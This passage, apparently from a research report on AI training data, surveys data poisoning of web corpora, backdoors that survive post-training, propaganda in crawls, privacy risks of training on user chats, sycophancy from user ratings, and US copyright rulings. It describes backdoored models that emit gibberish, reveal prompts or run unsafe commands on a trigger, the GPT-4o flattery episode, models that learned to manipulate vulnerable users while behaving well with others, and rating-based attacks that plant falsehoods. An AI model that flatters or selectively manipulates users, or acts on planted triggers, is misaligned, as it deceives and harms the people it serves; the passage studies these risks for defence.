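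The 0.13 percent estimate is a share of the pages crawled. The filters discard most ordinary pages too, so pages with planted comments could make up a larger share of the finished corpus. Other developers' pipelines may keep more or fewer comments than Dolma 3's.

Graf and colleagues use the figure of 250 documents to estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting. But their planted comments averaged fewer than 38 words, or about 50 tokens, while the documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. So 250 surviving comments would contain about 3 percent as much planted text, and neither study shows that this would be enough.

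Two further results are mildly reassuring. The researchers had GPT-4.1 repeatedly rewrite planted comments using feedback on which ones had passed the filters, but the survival rate did not significantly improve. This is probably because the filters score the whole page, so a short comment has little effect on whether the page passes. The researchers also checked whether an attacker could use automated advertisements instead. They found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's data, because most slots stay empty until a browser runs the page's code.

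### What remains after post-training

For an attack to work, text planted in the corpus must also affect the finished assistant. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favored one company over a competitor, using the pairs Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. They then compared the probabilities each model assigned to two answers that differed only in which company they favored. Without planted text, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, assigned the higher probability to the answer favoring the attacker's chosen company 52.5 percent of the time. The table shows how many percentage points planted text added to that figure.

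| Planted share of training tokens | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The middle column is concerning because one planted token in 100,000 produced more than half of the largest shift. Anyone who downloads a pre-trained model and adapts it only lightly could get most of that bias.

The results also fit the idea that the amount of planted text matters more than its share of the corpus. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a model with 65 million parameters at the 0.01 percent dose and one with 709 million at the 0.001 percent dose were both trained on between 260,000 and 290,000 planted tokens. Their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, even though the share of planted text in the larger model's corpus was only a tenth of that in the smaller model's.

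The last column is more reassuring because post-training removed about 86 percent of the shift at the largest dose. It removed less from smaller models, and the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40 percent of the shift. Some or all of what remained in the largest model may be noise, because it no longer increased steadily with the dose and the researchers tested only 20 new comparisons for each pair of companies. When the planted text looked like ordinary prose instead of a conversation, the largest model showed no remaining bias toward the attacker's company.

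But it would be wrong to conclude that post-training cleans a model in general. Zhang and colleagues trained models with up to seven billion parameters on corpora in which 0.1 percent of the tokens were planted, and then put them through two stages of post-training. They tested four aims:

- outputting gibberish after a trigger;
- revealing the prompt after a trigger, which could expose private instructions;
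- obeying harmful requests after a trigger;
- preferring a particular product or stating a particular falsehood, with no trigger.

All the attacks lasted except the third. The gibberish backdoor lasted even when planted text made up just 0.001 percent of the corpus. The researchers' result for products and falsehoods looks worse than Graf and colleagues' result, but the two teams used different post-training data, so it is hard to say which would apply to a commercial assistant.

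*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides more worrying evidence. The researchers planted a backdoor in pre-training that led to an unsafe command, then turned the models into agents that can run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor survived several stages of clean post-training and became more effective as the models grew from 0.6 billion to four billion parameters. It was much weaker when the researchers planted less text. Their main dose was 0.1 percent of tokens, which would require an attacker to plant far more than 250 documents.

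These differences may arise because post-training mainly changes behavior that its examples cover. Developers train assistants on many ordinary questions and harmful requests, and this training may correct a biased recommendation or a habit of obeying dangerous instructions. The clean examples never include the attacker's trigger, so they do little to change how the model behaves when the trigger appears. If this explanation is right, larger models may become harder to bias through comments but remain vulnerable to backdoors. This is uncertain because all these experiments used small models.

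Medicine is a particularly serious case because a single false answer can injure someone. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001 percent of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation. The model became more likely to give harmful medical answers, yet it scored as well as a clean model on standard medical tests. A hospital that chose a model by those scores would have no warning of the problem. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that clinical researchers often share pre-trained models, so the same planted errors could spread to several tools.

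### Does state propaganda reach chatbots?

Some governments publish enough text to influence a corpus without any trickery. State media outlets publish constantly in many languages, and their articles are usually free to read. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a search of FineWeb for articles from outlets in a database of state-controlled media. In several languages with little text online, these outlets supplied a large share of the web data, up to 17.8 percent for Uyghur. A filter for spam or poor grammar would be unlikely to remove these articles because they are professionally edited.

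Other propaganda may target models deliberately. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a model for European languages, cites investigations of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The investigators concluded that the network's main purpose was apparently to flood training data rather than to attract human readers. If those articles averaged 500 words, they would contain about 2.4 billion tokens, or 0.016 percent of a corpus the size of the original FineWeb. The share that reached a model would probably be smaller, because deduplication would remove many repeated articles.

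Tests of how often chatbots repeat disinformation have produced very different results. In March 2025, McKenzie Sadeghi and Isis Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the Pravda network about a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots and found that about 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to the network's sites. The results probably differ partly because NewsGuard included leading questions and requests from people who wanted to spread the claims. Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots mostly cite these sites when reliable sources have published little on a subject.

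Neither result shows that the network changed what the models learned in training. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, and several in NewsGuard's test cited the network's articles, which suggests that they found them by searching. To influence an answer this way, the network needs only one page that ranks highly for an unusual question, and that page doesn't have to get through training filters or affect the model's weights. The chatbot's developer can also respond much faster, because it can block the site from search results the same day, whereas removing a false claim from the weights requires correcting the model itself.

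Researchers could test whether a model picked up the Pravda network's claims in training or through search by asking the same questions with search turned on and off, and by including claims that first appeared after the model's training data ended. A model that repeats an old claim without search probably learned it in training, though possibly from another website. So far, the evidence that the network influences models through search is stronger than the evidence that it has poisoned their training data. State media in languages such as Uyghur are a more plausible influence on training, because they supply so much of the text in those languages.

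Without waiting for better evidence, the developers of TildeOpen filtered their Russian-language data by topic to remove state propaganda. They say they know of no language model developer that had done this before. They argue that Russian law suppresses opposing views on subjects such as the war in Ukraine and gay rights, so even a representative sample of Russian websites would be one-sided. This policy is reasonable, but it requires political judgements that spam filtering does not. Developers who adopt it should publish the topics and sources they remove so that others can challenge those choices.

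### Defenses in the data

The simplest defense for datasets made of links is for the publisher to include a hash of each file, so that users can reject any download that doesn't match. Publishers of six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied adopted such checks. The checks also reject harmless changes, such as a resized image, and they don't help if the file was already bad when the publisher collected it. For Wikipedia, the researchers recommend taking articles in random order or waiting before adding recent edits, so that moderators have time to revert vandalism.

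For ordinary web pages, developers can use provenance weighting, which gives less weight to text from sources that anyone can edit anonymously. This can work even when planted text reads well, because it depends on where the text came from and not on how it is written. But some backdoors need so few documents that filtering out enough of them is difficult. In the gibberish experiment, 250 documents were enough but 100 were not. If 5,000 planted documents would otherwise enter a corpus, a filter that catches 95 percent leaves 250, and one that catches 98 percent leaves 100. An attacker could get 250 past the second filter by planting 12,500, but a larger campaign is easier to notice.

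Provenance weighting would also remove useful text. Personal advice and local knowledge often come from people without a professional website, and some languages have few other sources. Developers could limit the loss by applying the strictest weights only to recent anonymous posts, or to subjects such as medicine where false claims do the most harm.

A more precise measure is to treat comments separately from the rest of the page. Currently, a good article can help a planted comment below it get through filtering. Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction programs could drop comments or send them through their own filters. Software could then search for similar comments across many unrelated sites, which whole-document deduplication misses because the surrounding pages differ. Dropping comments would lose little useful text on most news sites and blogs, but it would not work for forums,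 where the posts are the main text.

Developers can also compare snapshots of the same page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. Most new comments are genuine, so it might be better to use those that are still there several months later than to delete them all. The wait gives the site's moderators time to remove spam. This would do little on abandoned blogs, where nobody removes anything, and a page that appears in only one crawl has no earlier copy to compare. It would also delay the model's access to recent discussions.

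Some developers use a language model to rewrite noisy web pages in better prose, which can also remove planted text. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages with planted text, gibberish remained in only 1.2 percent of them, and the trigger in a backdoor for harmful requests remained in 6.7 percent. But claims that one company was better than another remained in 65.3 percent, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. Hu and colleagues also warn that a trigger can be ordinary-looking text, which rewriting might preserve.

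Website owners can make it harder to plant text by requiring accounts and limiting how fast anyone can post. The publishing software WordPress appeared on 85 percent of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could protect a large part of the web. But AI developers have no control over these measures, and many site owners have little reason to care what a crawler copies.

Graf and colleagues propose most of these measures without testing them, so how much planted text they would stop is still unknown. Developers could find out by adding harmless, recognizable comments to their own saved copies of web pages, running the whole pipeline and counting how many comments survive with each defense. They could also track how much genuine text each defense removes. This test requires no model training, and Graf and colleagues have published the code for theirs. Zhang and colleagues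 suggest leaving harmless backdoors in a full training run to see whether they last through post-training, which would also give researchers a known target when they search a finished model for backdoors.

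## Training on users' conversations and feedback

A company knows much more about the source of its users' chats than about the source of a scraped web page. But people tell chatbots things they would not post in public, and users' ratings of answers can train a model to behave badly, whether or not the users intend it.

Suppose the running club's organizer asks a chatbot to help answer an email from a member who collapsed at the spring race. Her doctor has found a rare heart condition, and she wants to run again in the autumn. The organizer pastes in her message, which includes her name and phone number. The chatbot's first draft sounds cold, so the organizer complains, then gives the warmer second draft a thumbs up.

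### What conversations add to scraped text

A web page might contain a finished email like this one, but the chat also contains the request, a failed attempt, an explanation of what was wrong with it and an answer that worked. Scraped text rarely includes these, and a developer inventing examples might never think of this task.

OpenAI, in *How your data is used to improve model performance*, argues that exposure to users' real problems makes its models more accurate, more capable and safer. The best evidence on the companies' own pages comes from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. GitHub trained its coding assistant, Copilot, on interactions with Microsoft employees, and programmers then accepted more of its suggestions in several programming languages. GitHub gives no figures, and a programmer may accept code that later proves faulty, but the result is plausible.

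Developers can get this material from volunteers instead of taking it by default. The million conversations in WildChat, which the Allen Institute used in its quality classifier, came from people who agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. People who accept such an offer probably differ from other users, so a company that relied on volunteers would learn less about some groups. It could partly correct for this by recruiting more people from those groups.

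### What six companies' policies allowed in 2025

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, these companies have nearly 90 percent of the American chatbot market. The researchers started with each company's main policy as of May 2025, followed its links to chatbot policies, and opened new accounts to find documents that appear during sign-up or in the settings. They collected 28 documents and labeled the passages by hand, using categories based mainly on California's privacy law. A second team member checked the labels.

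The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policies did not mention AI training. They relied instead on a notice in the chatbot, where Amazon tells users it may review and keep their interactions to develop AI models.

The study also reports that four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats, but the researchers inferred this for three of them. Google trains on chats from users aged 13 to 18 only if they opt in. The researchers included Amazon, Meta and OpenAI because they understood all three to accept teenagers and found no sign that the companies treat teenagers' chats differently. However, the study's summary table lists Amazon as not accepting teenagers. Microsoft excludes chats from users it knows to be under 18. Anthropic does not accept users under 18, but did not verify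 users' ages when they created accounts.

Users would have struggled to work any of this out. OpenAI described its practices across six documents, and most of the companies put important details about chatbots in secondary policies or help pages.

### What Claude users saw

Anthropic changed its policy while King and colleagues were finishing their study. Until then, it had trained on consumer chats only if users opted in. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, published in August 2025, presents the change as giving users a choice. Existing users had until October 8 to accept the new terms, after which they had to choose a training setting to continue using Claude.

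The choice appeared in a pop-up window. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* describes a large black "Accept" button, a faint "Not now" button and a small data-sharing switch that was already on. To accept the terms without sharing chats, a user had to turn off the switch before pressing "Accept", as BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* explained. New users choose the setting when they sign up.

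Anthropic's policy has been described as a choice for users and as a move to opt-out, and both descriptions are partly right. Anthropic showed existing users the setting before it began training on their chats, which is better than leaving it in a menu. But the setting was on by default, so anyone who pressed the obvious button without noticing the switch agreed to share their chats. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) therefore calls the policy a move from opt-in to opt-out. Calling it a choice would be more convincing if Anthropic had offered two equally prominent buttons or left the switch off.

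### Defaults in 2026

Most other large developers also train on individual users' chats unless those users opt out. The table combines the defaults listed in Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* with GitHub's and Apple's policies.

| Product | Default for individual users | How to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On | A setting |
| Claude | Switch already on in the 2025 pop-up | A setting |
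| Gemini | On | A setting that also stops saving chat history |
| Microsoft Copilot | On for text, off for voice | A setting |
| GitHub Copilot | On since April 2026 | A setting |
| Grok | On, including public posts on X | A setting |
| Meta AI | On | No way in the US; an objection form in the UK and EU |
| Siri | Off | Decline during setup |

Companies differ in how easily they let users refuse training. ChatGPT users can refuse and keep their chat history, but Gemini users have to give up theirs. Meta's American users can avoid training only by not using Meta AI. Its British and European users can object because their privacy laws give them that right, so Meta is evidently able to provide the option.

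GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) shows how much a coding assistant can collect. Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has used individual users' prompts, Copilot's suggestions and the surrounding code for training unless they opt out. The data can also include file names and project structure. GitHub does not train on the stored contents of private repositories, but it may use code from them that Copilot processes while someone is working. A programmer who thinks of the repository as private could easily miss that distinction. GitHub kept the preferences of users who had already refused to share data for product improvement.

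Apple asks users for permission before training its AI on their data. King and colleagues had cited it as a company that did not train on user data, but that changed in September 2026, when Miller (2026) reported on the new policy in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*. *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Miller's description of the setup screen, which offers "Share Audio and Text" or "Not Now". People who had agreed to share recordings to improve Siri were already giving Apple the same kinds of data, but Apple can now also use the data to train its general models.

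Almost all AI companies give business customers stronger protection. By default, OpenAI does not train on chats from its business, education and healthcare workspaces, or on what programmers send through its API. Anthropic and GitHub exempt their business products too. King and colleagues describe a two-tier system in which paying customers get privacy automatically, but individuals who pay for ChatGPT Pro or Claude Max still have to opt out. Companies get better terms because they negotiate contracts and have trade secrets to protect, while an individual can only accept the terms or leave. The business exemption doesn't cover an employee who pastes a confidential report into a personal account.

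### From a saved chat to a training example

If the organizer leaves the setting on, the company first stores the chat. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says the company may keep chats for training for up to five years in a form that no longer identifies the user. Google normally keeps Gemini chats for 18 months. King and colleagues found that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI keep at least some chats indefinitely. Keeping chats longer gives developers more data, but it also increases the amount that hackers could steal or courts could demand.

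Turning the setting off does not exclude every chat from training. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* says that if a user rates an answer, the company may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out. The organizer's thumbs up would therefore send the member's medical details along with the draft. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company also stores the whole conversation when a user rates an answer. It adds that Anthropic may use chats flagged for safety review whatever the setting, including to train models that detect misuse. Both companies could ask users which part of a conversation they want to send.

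Next, software separates the chat from the account and tries to remove personal information. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says the company automatically removes the link to the user's ID and uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. In King and colleagues' study, only Microsoft told users which specific types of data it removes from chats, such as names, phone numbers and addresses.

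Separating a chat from a user's account can make it harder for the user to have it deleted, because the company may no longer be able to tell whose chat it is. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account, or must keep it for legal or security reasons.

People may also read users' chats. OpenAI lets authorized staff and outside contractors read them to improve its models, unless the user has opted out, and it logs their access. Google has reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats and keeps those chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their history. King and colleagues cite a Business Insider investigation in which contractors who reviewed chats for Meta said they routinely saw identifying information. The reporters identified at least one user from the material.

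Reviewers can read only a tiny share of users' messages. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) reports that users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. If the average message had 30 words, a full-time reader would need about 18,000 years to get through one week's messages.

Developers therefore have to select chats automatically, perhaps by looking for high ratings, rare subjects or signs that a user was dissatisfied. For example, *WildFeedback* (Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to find messages in which users praise or correct an answer, summarize what those users seem to want and help produce pairs of better and worse answers. In the organizer's chat, the warm draft would become the better answer and the cold draft the worse one.

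Finally, the developer trains the model. It might learn to produce the warm draft, to prefer the warm draft to the cold one, or to predict the whole conversation as if it were a web page. The last method trains the model directly on the member's message, but the other two can also expose her details, because a helpful email often repeats them.

### Why removing names does not make a conversation anonymous

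Suppose the software removes the member's name and phone number, but the chat still includes her age, 43, her town and her rare heart condition. If the town has 40,000 people, about 20,000 are women and about 250 of them are 43. If the condition affects one person in 2,000, the expected number of other women there who match is about 0.12, so there is almost a 90 percent chance that she is the only one. Anyone who saw her collapse at the race would recognize her.

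In 2006, the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches from some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Reporters at the *New York Times* identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, by combining searches about her town, people with her surname and her health, none of which identified her on its own. A long chat usually reveals more than a list of searches because people explain their circumstances.

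Language models have made this kind of re-identification much easier. In December 2025, Anthropic published transcripts, without names, of 1,250 interviews that its AI had conducted with professionals. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li (2026) used widely available models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications. This revealed the publications' authors and, in some cases, exactly who the interviewee was. Scientists are easier to identify than most people because they publish detailed descriptions of their work, so the same method would probably identify a smaller share of ordinary chatbot users.

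Chats also contain many sensitive details besides names and numbers. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah et al., 2024) examined WildChat conversations and found personal information in unexpected places, including 48 percent of translation requests. It also found descriptions of drug use and sexual preferences. Deleting every such detail would remove much of what makes the chats useful. In the organizer's case, the warm draft makes little sense without the collapse and the diagnosis.

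Developers can at least make it harder to link several chats from the same person. According to *Apple: KI-Training jetzt doch mit persönlichen Nutzerdaten*, an article on the German site iphone-ticker.de, Apple labels shared Siri data with a random device number that changes several times an hour. This protects users much better than one permanent number, which let the reporters connect Arnold's searches. But changing the number does not help if a single conversation contains enough to identify someone.

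### What a fine-tuned model can reveal

A chat stored on the company's servers can leak through a breach or a careless reviewer. Once a model has trained on it, other users might also be able to extract parts of it. This risk is probably higher per document than for web pages, because post-training uses far fewer examples, may repeat them several times, and happens near the end of training, when Wei and colleagues found memorization strongest.

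For *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on court cases, emails and healthcare reviews, then tried to recover personal details from the models. Even when they applied differential privacy to each sentence, about 3 percent of the personal details leaked. One likely reason is that the same name can appear in many sentences. This kind of repetition also limits VaultGemma's guarantee.

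Training a model only on the chatbot's answers, with the user's messages as context, may not prevent it from revealing personal details in those messages. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuned models could reveal some personal details that appeared only in the inputs of their training examples, which the models were never trained to produce. The amount leaked varied with factors such as how often a detail appeared and the size of the model. Differential privacy greatly reduced the leakage in some settings but could make training unstable.

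Neither study tested a commercial assistant trained on real chats, so they don't show how often ChatGPT or Claude would reveal a user's details. The companies could measure this by adding invented conversations with random phone numbers to the chats before training, then checking whether the finished model gives those numbers a higher probability than other random ones.

The best-known case of a chatbot exposing private messages is Lee Luda, which the South Korean company Scatter Lab launched in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Scatter Lab ran apps, including Science of Love, that analyzed people's relationships from their conversations on the messaging service KakaoTalk, and it reused those conversations to build Luda. Users soon reported replies that contained real people's names and addresses, and Scatter Lab withdrew the chatbot within three weeks of its launch.

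South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab about 103 million won ($92,000) in April 2021. It found that the company had trained its chatbot Luda on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. Luda also chose its replies from a database of about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, so a real message could appear word for word without the model memorizing anything. Scatter Lab had told its users that it might use their data to develop new services, but the commission decided that they could not have expected this to include Luda.

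The users' partners and friends had not agreed even to that, and neither had the running club member, who may never have used a chatbot. An opt-in setting would protect the organizer's privacy but not hers, so a developer that asks permission still needs to filter out what its users reveal about other people.

### When ratings reward flattery

To learn from ratings, a developer can train a reward model to estimate how likely users are to approve of an answer, then use its scores in reinforcement learning. This works well if people give a thumbs up to answers that are correct and useful. But many users cannot tell whether a medical or legal answer is correct, and most people enjoy hearing that they are right, so they may also approve of answers that are wrong or that only agree with them.

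Developers usually combine several scores. Suppose that Q is an answer's score from trained reviewers, U is its predicted approval by users, and w is the weight given to users. The total reward is

R = (1 − w) × Q + w × U.

An honest answer about a bad business plan might have a Q of 0.8 and a U of 0.5, while a flattering one has a Q of 0.6 and a U of 0.9. If the weight w on U is 0.2, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If w is 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. With these scores, any w above one third trains the model to flatter, even though nothing about the users or the reviewers has changed.

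OpenAI believes something like this happened with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company released the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become much too agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the model validated users' doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

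The ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI suspects that these changes each looked good alone but did harm together. The usual tests missed the problem. The model did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. A trial that measures whether users like a model will not show that it has learned to please them too much. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and relied on the evaluation and trial results.

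Ratings can also make a model treat some users worse than others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users, a few of whom rewarded manipulative or harmful answers. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would probably see nothing wrong. The experiment shows that this can happen but not how often, because simulated users are simpler than real ones.

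Ratings can still be useful. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Meta in which researchers trained a model to earn more heart reactions. The model received 28 percent more of them in a live test, but training it harder to earn hearts also led it to exploit the measure. Ratings are probably most reliable for finding failures. If many answers to tax questions get a thumbs-down, a developer can ask a tax expert to review them and decide which were wrong.

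### Deliberate manipulation of ratings

People have for years deliberately misled chatbots that learn from their users. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay within a day of its launch because users had taught it to post racist and abusive messages. Modern assistants do not usually learn from each conversation immediately, so an attacker has to get misleading data into a later round of training.

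A user may be able to change what a model tells other people just by rating its responses. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hilel and colleagues had an attacker ask a model to choose at random between repeating a false statement and a harmless one. The attacker gave the false statement a thumbs up and the harmless one a thumbs down. After training on this feedback, the model was more likely to repeat the falsehood to people who asked ordinary questions. The researchers used the method to plant invented facts, insecure programming habits and fake financial news.

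The attacker needs neither access to the training data nor a website that a crawler might visit. The attack works because the rating is applied to the false statement as if it were the model's own answer, although the attacker supplied it in the prompt. The researchers tested the attack on an open model, so it is unclear how much feedback an attacker would need to affect a commercial assistant, whose developer filters the ratings and mixes them with other data.

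Some backdoor attacks may require a lot of poisoned data. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tried to make a trigger phrase unlock harmful answers by corrupting the comparisons used to train the reward model. The attacker had to control about 5 percent of the comparisons for the backdoor to survive in the finished model, or 50,000 for a company that trains on a million. Souly and colleagues needed far fewer examples when they fine-tuned a model directly on harmful answers, probably because that method doesn't rely on a reward model to transfer the backdoor. Developers should therefore be most careful with conversations that they use as examples of good answers.

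Companies can also defend against false ratings in ways they can't defend against planted web pages, because they can see which account gave each rating. They can limit the influence of any one account, look for groups of new accounts that praise the same claim, and discard ratings of text that the user told the model to repeat. Companies must run these checks before they separate chats from accounts, or use a temporary code that links one person's ratings without revealing who they are. An attacker with thousands of realistic accounts could still get past these checks, so companies should have experts check new factual claims before training on answers that users liked.

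## What the law allows developers to collect and train on

Scraping a web page can raise questions under copyright, contract and data protection law, and a developer may comply with one but not the others. A running club's online race report, for example, can raise all three. Its author owns the copyright in the wording, the club's website may have terms that ban automated copying, and the organizer's name and phone number are personal data, which European law protects even on a public page.

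| | Copyright | Contract | Data protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The wording of the report, but not the race results | The conditions for using the website | The organizer's name, address and number |
| Who can object | The author | The website's owner | The organizer or a regulator |
| Developer's usual answer | Fair use (in the US) | It never agreed to the terms, or copyright law overrides them | Legitimate interest (in the EU) |

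### How fair use works

US copyright law has no specific rule on AI training. Developers rely on fair use, a general defense that permits some copying without the owner's permission. A judge weighs four factors:

- the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose;
- the nature of the original, since the law protects fiction more strongly than factual writing;
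- how much of the original the user copied;
- the effect on the market for the original.

Judges weigh the fair use factors rather than just counting how many favor each side, and purpose and market effect usually decide the case. For example, training usually involves copying whole works, but a court may accept this if the purpose is new enough.

### Two rulings on books

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled in cases about language models trained on books. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) explains that in one of them, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use because it was transformative. He also held that scanning print books Anthropic had bought was fair use, but that downloading millions of books from pirate libraries and keeping them in a general-purpose collection was not.

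Anthropic settled the claims over the pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval on July 20, 2026. The settlement covers about 482,000 works, at roughly $3,000 each before legal fees. Anthropic had won on training, but the piracy claims still exposed it to damages under US law of $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. For 482,000 works, the total could have been from about $360 million to $72 billion.

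Anthropic told the court that none of its commercially released models had trained on the pirated datasets, so the settlement's $3,000 per book mainly compensates authors for the downloading and storage, not for training. Authors can still sue over Claude's outputs, Anthropic's conduct from August 25, 2025 onwards, and books not on the settlement's list.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, 13 authors sued over Meta's Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on fair use, but only because of weaknesses in the authors' case. According to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), he found no meaningful evidence that Llama's output would flood the market for their books. He also wrote that copying works to train AI models will often be illegal and that companies will generally need to pay for it.

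The two judges disagreed about whether a flood of new books would count as harm. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write, since the children might later write competing books. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a model lets one person produce a huge number of competing works in very little time. His view is more convincing because fair use depends partly on the size of the effect on the market, but that effect is hard to prove. Authors could compare sales in genres with many AI-written books to sales in genres with few. Even if they found a large difference, Meta could argue that a model trained only on other people's books would have done the same damage.

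The *Kadrey* case continues over how Meta got the books. In March 2026, the court let the authors add a claim that Meta had made parts of the books available to other users while downloading them through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. In both cases, a developer that won on training still faced claims over how it had acquired the books.

### The first ruling on appeal

On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training. It ruled against ROSS Intelligence, whose search tool answered lawyers' questions with passages from about ten million judicial opinions. Anyone may copy the opinions, but Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service adds headnotes, which are short summaries written by its editors. National Law Review's *Headnote to Self* reports that ROSS's contractor used thousands of headnotes to write the questions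 in about 25,000 training memos. The ruling concerned 2,243 of those headnotes.

ROSS never showed the headnotes to its users, but it used them to build a competitor to Westlaw. The court called this use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). The court also found that ROSS threatened both Westlaw's existing business and a growing market for licensing headnotes as training data.

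Authors Alliance (2025), a non-profit group for writers, had argued for fair use in the appeal, saying that copying a work to extract facts and ideas is highly transformative and that the law allows copying as an intermediate step for many purposes. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* explains that the court accepted intermediate copying only when it is necessary to reach unprotected material. ROSS could have trained on the opinions themselves, but it used the headnotes because that was easier.

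Publishers may try the same argument against chatbot developers. They could point out that models trained on the openly licensed Common Pile did about as well as comparable models. They could then argue that developers use unlicensed text only because it is easier to get. Developers can reply that the Common Pile is too small for their largest models. They can also argue that if their use is highly transformative, they have less need to show that it was necessary.

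The court did not decide whether training a chatbot is fair use. It noted that ROSS's tool could not generate original text, unlike the models in *Bartz* and the pending OpenAI case.

### News articles and the OpenAI case

*New York Times v. OpenAI* concerns articles on news websites, so it is closer to ordinary web scraping than the cases about books are. It is now part of a group of lawsuits before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. On September 4, 2026, OpenAI asked him to rule that pre-training on news articles is fair use. The Rio Times found no ruling by November 5, and Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) listed the case as pending that month.

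The US government supports the developers. Mondaq's *U.S. Government Backs Fair Use For AI Training In OpenAI Copyright Litigation* (2026) describes a brief in which the government asks the court to judge training separately from outputs. In the government's view, training on copyrighted text is fair use by itself, but a publisher could still sue if a chatbot reproduced an article. The government also warns that requiring licenses would slow American AI development and favor the few companies that can afford them. Copyright scholar Sag thinks the government is mostly right (*DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, 2026).

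The *New York Times* and other news organizations replied that the brief was inconsistent with the views of the US Copyright Office (Weld, 2026, *News Groups Call Out DOJ's Backing Of Fair Use In AI Fight*). In May 2025, the Office had concluded that some AI training would be fair use and some would not. It considered non-commercial research likely to be fair if the model did not reproduce the works, and copying pirated works to make competing content unlikely to be fair.

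Judging training and outputs separately makes sense for most web pages, because a model will probably never reproduce them. But it doesn't fully address the publishers' concerns, since a chatbot that summarizes the news could replace a newspaper without copying any of its sentences.

Publishers also argue that unlicensed training costs them license fees. Developers call this circular, because they owe no fee if their use is fair. Chhabria rejected the lost-fee argument for books, while the Third Circuit accepted it against ROSS. Each new license makes it harder to say that no market for licenses exists, though a company may pay for data to avoid a lawsuit or to get it in a more convenient form.

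The person who wrote the running club's race report would probably gain little even if the publishers won, because few people register the copyright in a race report. Under US law, authors generally have to register an American work before suing over it, and they can claim the fixed damages per work only if they registered early enough.

### Does a model contain copies?

A court may also have to decide whether the finished model is itself a copy of its training data. If it is, a company that distributes the model may infringe copyright even in a country where it wasn't trained. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions about different models.

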